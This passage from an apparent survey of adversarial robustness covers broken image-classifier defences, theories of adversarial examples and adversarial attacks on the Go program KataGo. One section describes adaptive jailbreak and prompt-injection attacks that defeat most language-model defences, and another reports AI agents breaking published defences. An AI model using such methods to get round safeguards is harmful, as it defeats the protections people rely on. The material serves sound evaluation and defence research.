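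Some of these defences hid the gradient with randomness. The second defence in the table randomly resizes and pads each image, so the gradient for one random draw poorly predicts the gradient for the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation. This reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

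PixelDefend purifies images through a very long computation, and its designers thought nobody could compute useful gradients through it. An attacker doesn't have to, because the purified image is close to the original, so computing the gradient as if purification left the image unchanged works here as well.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each brightness value with a string of ones and zeros. Its designers had already published the evidence against it. Their white-box attack left the network with 80% accuracy, while examples transferred from another network left it with 67%. An attacker who knows everything about a network should do at least as well as one who knows nothing, so the white-box attack must have been failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. Athalye and colleagues list further signs that an attack is at fault. One-step attacks may beat iterated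 ones, random guessing may find adversarial examples that gradients miss, or raising epsilon, the limit on the change, may bring no more successes. An attack may also fail even with no limit on the change, when it should always succeed.

The attacks could not push accuracy below what two of the papers had claimed, and both of those papers used adversarial training. One had claimed only 16% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.015, because its defence had been tested properly with a strong attack. The other was by Mądry and colleagues. Adding thermometer encoding to their method made it less robust, because the network then trained against an attack too weak to improve it much.

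### When designers attack their own defences

Designers responded to these studies by including adaptive attacks in their papers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them, though they didn't reduce every one to zero accuracy. They had picked papers that illustrated different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. But they reported every defence they had initially selected, and all the designers who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

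One of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, is designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image make the output jump. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. They had run their attacks for 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and had assumed that an attack without gradients could not do better than one with them. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far lower than it would have been with adversarial training alone.

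Another defence, The Odds are Odd, adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. The usual attacks produce images that are either unusually close to the boundary between two labels or classified with unusually high confidence, and the defence detected both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an image whose logits matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. This reduced detection to 17%, or to 10% for a more elaborate version of the defence. Accounting for the noise during the search reduced it to 0%.

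A third defence was so random that it mislabelled an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence mislabelled it.

None of this required new tools. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence and called it adaptive, without asking how their own defence might fail. The attacks Tramèr and colleagues built were consistently simpler than those in the defence papers. They said some of the ideas behind these defences may still have merit, but that designers would need a strong adaptive evaluation to show it. They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

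### Defences for language models

Research on language models then repeated much of this history. In a 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 defences with attack success rates above 90%. They think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier. Designers commonly check whether a defence stops a fixed list of prompts that worked on an older model. Others run a general-purpose automated attack with little computing power and don't adapt it to the defence.

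Nasr and colleagues attacked several kinds of defence, from added instructions in the prompt to further training of the model, using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a public competition with over 500 participants. Two of the defences counter prompt injection by making the user's request more prominent than the untrusted material. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Competitors recorded 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. A defence against jailbreaks failed 98% of the time under one automated method and 96% under another.

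The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited errors in the scoring. Where they could, they tested each defence on its designer's own benchmark, so the percentages don't show which defence is best.

The study also found that skilled people still routinely beat algorithms at finding adversarial text, and that gradient methods are particularly unreliable for this. With images, a simple algorithm that takes little computation does far better than any person. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence for a language-model defence than for an image-classifier defence, and a convincing test of a language-model defence has to include people. Such tests are slow and expensive, which is probably part of the reason designers favour fixed lists.

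### Adversarial training and the standard tests

Adversarial training survived because its designers included the attack in the method. For each batch of training images, the method of Mądry and colleagues first searches for the worst change within epsilon and then adjusts the network's parameters to get the altered images right:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

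The inner search is projected gradient descent, the same iterated attack that others would use to test the resulting network. An attacker can still follow the network's gradients, but the attack succeeds less often. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that the method was hard to use on ImageNet, which has much larger images, and that training against one kind of change gave only limited protection against others.

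The failed defences also led to advice on testing. Athalye and colleagues ask designers to state a threat model and make a testable claim, such as 90% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.031 against a white-box attacker. They recommend releasing the code and the trained model. The last step before publication should be an adaptive attack on the finished defence. If the designer changes the defence afterwards, the attack has to be redesigned.

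A designer can follow all this advice and still run a weak attack, so Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled a standard suite, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It contains two versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so can get past some kinds of masking. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. On some classifiers one or more of the four failed badly, but at least one always worked well. Talluri, an independent researcher, reports in the survey *AUTO-ART* (2026) that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models and got lower robust accuracy than the designers had in all but one case, often by more than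 10 percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it also shows the best known estimate of each defence's accuracy, so a later, stronger attack can correct an entry. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for the usual limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel, published between 2018 and 2024, but only 30 for ImageNet.

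According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the top CIFAR-10 entry in mid-2026 was still a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, who reported a robust accuracy of about 74%. The best credible figure in 2017 was 45.8%, from Mądry and colleagues, so robust accuracy rose by about 28 percentage points in seven years. AutoAttack is generally a harsher test than the one Mądry's group used, so the comparison probably understates the progress. Still, ordinary classifiers already got 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right in 2017. The most robust classifier fails on about a quarter of these small photographs, which show only ten kinds of object, when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 3%.

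### Is the attacker too strong?

Few real attackers know a defence's parameters and have weeks to study it with unlimited computing power. A designer could fairly object that a defence which fails only against such an attacker may do well against everyone else. Nasr and colleagues answer that they are testing whether a defence works at all, not measuring how hard it is to break. Athalye and colleagues similarly write that if an attack takes one second on one defence and ten seconds on another, the second is no more robust than the first.

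The reply is sound for these papers. The image defences that Athalye's and Tramèr's groups broke had all been presented as robust to white-box attacks, and both groups stayed within the limits the designers had set. Many of the defences also failed against much weaker attackers. Six of the ten detectors did badly against an attacker who didn't know they were in use, and the attacker who trained a copy on different data did nearly as well as the one with full access. The attack that broke distillation on digits required little more than dividing by 100.

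In other cases, the amount of computation does matter. The attack on k-Winners Take All computes 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million for one image, against 40 or fewer in a single run of the designers' own attacks. That might count as a success if the only aim were to make attacks require more computation, but two million is the number used by the first attack that worked, and nobody had tried to reduce it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a smooth substitute might allow a direct attack, and a later attacker might need far fewer gradients.

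*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examined the complaint experimentally, testing whether nine recent defences still help against an adaptive attacker without white-box access, and how the answer changes with the attacker's strength. An operator deciding whether to install a defence needs this kind of information, which the success rates in Nasr and colleagues' study don't provide. Those rates show that the designers' near-zero figures were wrong as measures of robustness, but a defence that stops 99% of copied attacks may still be worth having if most attackers use only those.

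### How reliable are the attacks themselves?

Every robust accuracy above depends on the attack used to measure it, and recent work has found problems with the attacks too. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks, scoring each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved on each image. The self-tuning form of projected gradient descent, which AutoAttack includes in two versions, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 when run from one software library and 26% from another. Cinà and colleagues attributed such gaps to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A designer using the second library would have measured much higher robustness for the same network.

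Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack's results don't show how far it is from the worst case. A high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the score doesn't show which. They built alternative suites from a larger pool of attacks and tested them on 13 defences not used to build the suites. For changes measured by L2 distance, the new suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with fewer queries to the model. Under the per-pixel limit that most of the leaderboard uses, it did so on at most 10. AutoAttack is therefore still hard to improve on for the case it is best known for. Their estimate of the worst case is also the best result from a pool of known attacks, so it can't show how much stronger an attack not yet invented might be.

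Scionis and colleagues also object to ranking defences at a single epsilon, because a network that resists small changes better than another may resist large ones worse. When they varied epsilon, in this case the limit on L2 distance, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. A lead of a point or two at the standard setting therefore means little by itself.

Gradient masking still turns up in trusted defences. Talluri's survey cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings and so looks more robust than it is. Another 2025 study in the survey examined defences that clean up an image with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, before classifying it. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly, and the apparent robustness collapsed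 when the researchers corrected them. PixelDefend had failed in much the same way seven years earlier. Tools that produce proofs can also be faulty, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

These errors will take a long time to find if people have to design every strong attack by hand. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can design the attacks instead. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri describes, the best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises and 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21%. These percentages are probably out of date because the models are more than a year old, but agents could already break some published defences without a person designing the attack.

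## What do attacks teach about how models work?

Two image classifiers can score almost the same on ordinary test images while relying on different properties of those images, and an attack can reveal the difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained two such networks on edited versions of CIFAR-10. On unaltered test images, the first network got 87.7% right and the second 85.4%. When an attacker could change each image by an L2 distance of up to 0.25, the first network's score fell to 0.8% and the second's to 48.2%.

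Researchers use attacks to find out what a network has learned. They still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. The main explanations are that networks are too linear, that inputs in spaces with many dimensions are always close to ones the network gets wrong, and that networks rely on real patterns that people don't use.

### Too much linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity, because in a linear model thousands of tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Designers build deep networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. If linearity is the cause, adversarial examples should fill broad regions rather than rare pockets. They tested this by changing an image of one handwritten digit by increasing amounts in the attack's direction. The network's scores for the ten labels changed in nearly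 straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of epsilon, the size of the change.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests a much less linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about images close to a learned template. The network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. When shown random noise, a standard network was more than 50% sure that it saw a particular digit in 98% of the images, while the RBF network never was. But RBF networks handle ordinary variation between images poorly, and deeper versions that resisted attacks failed to fit even their training data.

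Ilyas and colleagues object that some adversarial examples lie where the network does not behave linearly, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity explains well how small changes add up, but not why training gives so much weight to patterns that people can't see.

### Errors are never far away

The geometric explanation applies to any classifier, linear or not. For some kinds of data, every boundary between classes provably passes close to a large share of the inputs.

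Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. A typical input has length √10,000 = 100. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of one the classifier gets wrong, whatever the shape of the region where it errs. An attacker who can move an input by about 2.3% of its length can therefore cause an error on at least half of them. If each input had only four numbers, its typical length would be 2, so the same move would be larger than the input. Better training hardly helps, because the distance rises only to 4.75 even if the classifier errs just once in a million inputs.

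Photographs don't follow a normal distribution, and nobody knows how close they come to such a limit. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these limits may exist, but point out that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, so geometry can't be the whole explanation. People also label the altered photographs correctly, so the pictures don't make the errors unavoidable.

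### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image:

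average of [ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that a linear feature's usefulness under attack is its original usefulness minus the largest shift the attacker can cause. A feature with a usefulness of 0.8 that an attacker can shift by 0.3 keeps 0.5, so it is robust. A feature with a usefulness of 0.6 that an attacker can shift by 2 drops to −1.4, so the attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature.

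To test whether networks learn such non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a new class for each training image. In one version they chose it at random, and in another they always took the next class in the dataset's list, so that every bird became a "cat" and every cat a "deer". They then altered the image towards that class with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, staying within an L2 distance of 0.5.
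3. They labelled each altered image with its new class. To a person, the result looked like a set of normal photographs with wrong labels.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet's animal photographs into nine broad classes. The new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images was:

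| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A person who learned from the fixed-class version would do even worse, because they would learn to call birds cats and cats deer. The second network had seen the label "cat" only on pictures of birds, but it recognised many real cats. It could not have learned anything about cats from the alterations if they had been meaningless quirks of the first network. The faint pattern that turned a bird into a "cat" must also occur in real photographs of cats.

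The two networks at the start of this section came from a related experiment. To try to keep only the features that a robust network uses, Ilyas and colleagues took random training images and altered each one until an adversarially trained network's last inner layer responded to it as it did to a second image. They then gave the altered image the second image's label. Ordinary training on these altered images produced the network that scored 48.2% under attack. When they used an ordinary network to alter the images instead, training produced the network that scored 0.8%.

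The editing removed only some of the weakness, since adversarial training reached 82.5% accuracy under the same attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with a harsher test that allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. Ordinary training on the edited images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

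### The replies in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the experiment, with responses from the original team. Some of the comments proposed other reasons why the new networks had learned anything.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations had also carried faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature averages zero for both labels before the attack. Afterwards it averages +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog", which is enough to learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier on robust features alone, and it scored 23.5% on real CIFAR-10 images after learning from the random-class set. (He compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The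 CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leak could explain a larger share than his comparison suggests.)

The fixed-class set doesn't have this problem. Its images labelled "cat" would all be dogs, with a feature value of about −0.9, so a classifier relying on the visible features would learn the wrong answer. Goh's classifier scored 6.8% on that set, worse than guessing, and he concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7%.

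Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images have not been altered. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of test images right, and had it label the training set. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images the first had labelled wrongly, and it got 49.7% of the test images right. In another experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this.

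The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the first network's features pass to the second network, and that these could help on real photographs only if they were useful there. This seems right for photographs, but Wallace also trained a small network on 32 random points with random labels, where there was nothing general to learn. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions of those points with the wrong labels, still recovered 23 of the 32 original labels. Some information about one network can therefore pass to another even when the data contain no useful features.

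Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that teach a new network almost nothing. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and blueness is a real clue. To avoid such clues, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same data. He then searched for changes that fooled the target network but left the other ten giving the right answer. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, he found:

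| Measure | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Real test accuracy after training on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The last row gives the result of repeating the fixed-class experiment with Nakkiran's images. A network trained on them learned what a person would have learned, and assigned 75.9% of test images to the class after the correct one in the list.

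Nakkiran also built a dataset in which the classes have no fragile features. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by nearly 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image when an attacker changed the pixels by 0.01. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, so the cause in this case was overfitting, which a designer can fix.

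Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. They argued that fixing bugs would not be enough, because networks also rely on useful patterns that an attacker can change. Nakkiran's results do not contradict that argument, although the title of the original paper could be read as making the stronger claim that no such bugs exist.

The definition of a non-robust feature was less successful. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as both useful and non-robust. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features by that definition. Engstrom and colleagues conceded the flaw but noted that Goh's mixtures couldn't have produced their result, because an attack on such a mixture would change only its useless part, and a network trained on the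 altered images would fail on real ones.

### Why attacks transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they made adversarial digits with a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier and a nonlinear radial basis function (RBF) network. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and the RBF network were both wrong, they agreed only 54.3% of the time.

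Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns and fail when an attacker changes them. They trained networks of five designs on the fixed-class images. The original adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. Nakkiran's images fit the same trend, because they don't fool other networks and networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images.

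Transfer also makes some obvious defenses less effective. Combining several networks gives little protection if they share a weakness. When Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve networks, images designed to fool just one of them still caused an error rate of 87.9%. Replacing a broken classifier with another trained on the same data may therefore fail to stop the same images.

Crawford and colleagues used transfer to test whether attacks exploit bugs specific to one network. They trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting points and recorded how much an adversarial change affected the copies. A score near 0 means the change exploited such a bug, and a score of 1 means the copies responded as if the image had really changed class. Weak attacks on ordinary networks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed shared features. Adversarially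 trained networks resisted bug-based attacks well, and on CIFAR-10 an attacker needed changes of about 32 brightness levels to alter their features enough for an attack to succeed.

As a check, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but 86% of images designed not to transfer returned to the correct label. The tool depends on copies of a network learning the same features, which Crawford and colleagues say may not happen for some network designs. They also say that bugs and features probably lie on a spectrum.

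### Do the same changes sway people?

Researchers call a change imperceptible when people don't notice it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, since a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. A comment in *Distill* described networks that had learned to identify about half of ImageNet's test photographs from versions filtered so heavily that they looked plain grey to people.

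However, people are not completely immune to adversarial images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered images to fool a group of classifiers and showed them to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers made more mistakes on these than on control images, which had the same alterations added upside down. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed volunteers two altered photographs and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. The volunteers chose the one altered to make models more likely to label it a cat more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels.

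These results suggest that people and classifiers are sensitive to some of the same patterns. But people showed only a slight preference in a forced choice, which is a much weaker effect than mistaking a bird for a cat, as classifiers do almost every time under an ordinary attack.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, asks whether the patterns are real aspects of the world or artefacts. For example, if a hospital photographs its sickest patients with a particular camera, traces of that camera will predict illness in every test drawn from the hospital's records but fail elsewhere. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues can't show whether a pattern is real or an artefact, because its test images come from the same source as its training images. The question matters for medicine, since *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical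 images* (2026) repeats the experiment on five sets of medical images and reports that such patterns are common there too.

### Too many features in too little space

A newer explanation, from research on the inner workings of networks, is that attacks exploit interference between features. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if only a few are active at once, which is called superposition. But the features' 100 directions can't all be at right angles in 20 dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Training makes networks filter out small amounts of this interference, but an attacker can make it add up. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker activates each of those by 0.1, the feature receives 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is similar to the linear explanation, except that the small effects add up across features inside the network.

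In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on toy networks of that size. Changing the data so that the networks used more superposition generally made them easier to attack, and training them on attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could only estimate superposition indirectly, by training a second network to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The rebuilding worked better for robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that they use less superposition. An iterated attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

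Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition. The superposition explanation is also compatible with the one based on non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes networks drop their non-robust features, and that the remaining features overlap less because there are fewer to store.

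Recent work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. Crawford's group used ResNets, a design about a decade old, as did Gorton and Lewis. A chatbot that complies with a persuasive prompt may be failing for quite different reasons.

### What an attack cannot show

A successful attack proves that a model can fail, but not why it fails. Nakkiran's attack and the ordinary one fooled the target network almost equally often, and only the retraining experiment showed that they exploited different weaknesses.

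An attack also doesn't show how often the failure will occur in use. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues got about 5% of unaltered images wrong, but it got every image wrong under an attack of L2 size 0.5. An ordinary photograph of a dog will almost never contain the exact pattern that an attacker computes, just as a superhuman Go program's ordinary opponents may never find its blind spot. To learn how often a weakness causes errors in practice, researchers have to examine ordinary inputs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) does this for non-robust features by identifying unaltered test photographs on which robust networks outperform standard ones. It presents evidence that non-robust features cause standard networks to make errors on these photographs.

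## What did beating a superhuman Go program show, and why was it disputed?

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, and it normally beats the best human players easily. In 2022, researchers began training programs solely to beat KataGo. The best of them won 97% of its games, although a Go novice could beat it comfortably. Go players and game theorists disputed how much the first version of the result showed, but a second attack answered most of their objections.

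The researchers chose KataGo because they wanted a strong target. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project had beaten simulated humanoids that learned to compete by playing one another. Those humanoids performed below human level, so they might have failed simply because they were weak. That explanation could not apply to KataGo, which played at a superhuman level.

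### Exploitability

Exploitability is the most an opponent can gain on average against a fixed strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, let a win score 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If a player picks rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, gaining an average of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points a game. Always playing rock would gain nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 0.10. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.10. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because every response breaks even on average.

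Strength in self-play doesn't limit how exploitable a program is. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock draws every game against a copy of themselves but loses every game to paper, so their exploitability is 1, the maximum. A program that beats its earlier versions can be just as exploitable. Suppose each new version learns the best reply to the last one, so that paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each new version beats the last in every game, but all of them have an exploitability of 1.

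KataGo learned Go mainly by playing against itself. This works well because the opponent is always at the right level, but a program trained this way learns very little about the kinds of positions that never come up in its own games.

Game theorists have studied less exploitable ways of training for decades, and their best-known success was in poker. Counterfactual regret minimisation also has a program play against itself, but at each decision the program records how much better or worse the other actions would have done, and it shifts towards those that would have done better. It finally plays the average of its strategies over all of training rather than the latest one. In the rock, paper, scissors cycle, that average is a third of each, which nobody can exploit. A program built on this method beat professional poker players in work published in 2018. But the method is hard to scale to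 games with as many positions as Go.

Go is also too large for anyone to compute the best response to KataGo, but an adversary that wins gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, much as a successful attack on an image classifier gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the two sides take each colour equally often, two perfect players would average 0. An adversary that wins 97% of its games averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 a game, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94.

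### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network identifies promising moves and estimates who will win. The search then simulates how the game might continue after each move. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of simulated continuations per move. The network alone plays at about the level of a top-100 European professional, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

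According to Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team trained its adversary with much the same method that produces strong Go programs, but made two changes. First, the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Second, when the adversary's search simulated KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the move.

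This is a grey-box threat model. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but cannot read its parameters or compute gradients through it.

An untrained adversary would lose every game to a superhuman opponent and have nothing to learn from, so the researchers started it against old, weak versions of KataGo playing without search. Whenever the adversary won consistently, they replaced its opponent with a stronger version. Once it could beat the newest network, they gradually increased that network's search.

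### The early pass

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

The first adversary was trained with less than 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, placed a few hopeless stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo seemed to be far ahead and passed too, which ended the game.

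Two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won. The researchers instead scored the games by a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without the players' agreement. Under these rules, a stone is removed only if it is provably dead, and an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the adversary holds a corner of 80 points and KataGo has 60 stones elsewhere, with 10 stray adversary stones among them. The remaining 211 points are empty and form a single region. Human players would remove the strays and give KataGo 60 + 10 + 211 = 281 points against 80. The computer leaves the strays on the board, so the empty region touches both colours and counts for neither player. KataGo then gets 60 points and the adversary 90. White usually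 receives about 7 extra points for moving second, too few to change the result.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported that this adversary won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search, and more than 80% when KataGo used enough search to be near-superhuman. Another conference abstract of the paper gives the second figure as more than 50%. In both abstracts, the researchers describe the result as, to their knowledge, the first successful end-to-end attack on a Go program at the level of a top professional.

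### Four objections to the first attack

Go players soon objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality. It had won under the rules people play by, and people use it to study human games. One critic said he could just as well declare that five stones in a row wins and then beat KataGo at that.

One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, including some similar to those in the experiment, and that its network receives the current rules as an input. Under the training rules, KataGo did not have to capture stray stones inside territory it held unconditionally. But its territory in the published games did not meet that condition, so it would have lost under those rules too. A Go player who had raised the objection withdrew it after checking this.

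Gleave and colleagues add that KataGo has no information about how people play Go, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. I think this answers the claim that the network had no chance to learn better, but it is a weaker argument that the behavior matters. A program that passes when the game is effectively over is doing what its users want, and its developer had little reason to train it against opponents who exploit the scoring.

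A more damaging objection was that the experiment used very little search. KataGo's network rated the pass highly, but searching ahead to the opponent's reply would have shown that KataGo would lose if the opponent also passed. Critics pointed out that hardly anyone runs KataGo with so little search. The researcher agreed that more search solved the problem, and described the result as a genuine exploit of the network.

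According to a participant in the same discussion, KataGo's developer, David Wu, had tried and failed to reproduce the attack. The attack reportedly fooled the network without search, but even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes. Wu reportedly suspected a bug in the code KataGo uses to play matches against itself. The team later wrote that Wu had independently confirmed the weakness. Both reports can be true if he confirmed it for the network without search.

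Specialists in multi-agent systems accepted the result but thought it was already known. One called simple self-play's failure to produce unexploitable players "textbook level material" and hoped that researchers would stop rediscovering known facts. The authors replied that they understood why such a scholar would be unsurprised, but that most machine-learning experts they had spoken to beforehand expected the attack to fail. They also thought that the limits of self-play should be common knowledge because so many celebrated programs rely on it.

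The researchers conceded that, in theory, self-play can leave a weakness. But the theory does not predict how large the weakness is in a particular program or how much effort it takes to find, and the experiment measured both. The remark about experts is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not say how many they had asked.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers easily fixed the pass attack by hard-coding KataGo not to pass in unfavourable positions. The old adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it exploited a different weakness.

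The new adversary first makes a small living group inside KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties one at a time. KataGo treats the ring as almost indestructible and plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or two before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

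After about 200 million training steps, this adversary was winning more than 95% of games against KataGo without search. It took another 300 million to beat KataGo reliably at 4,096 visits. In the final tests the adversary always used 600 visits:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
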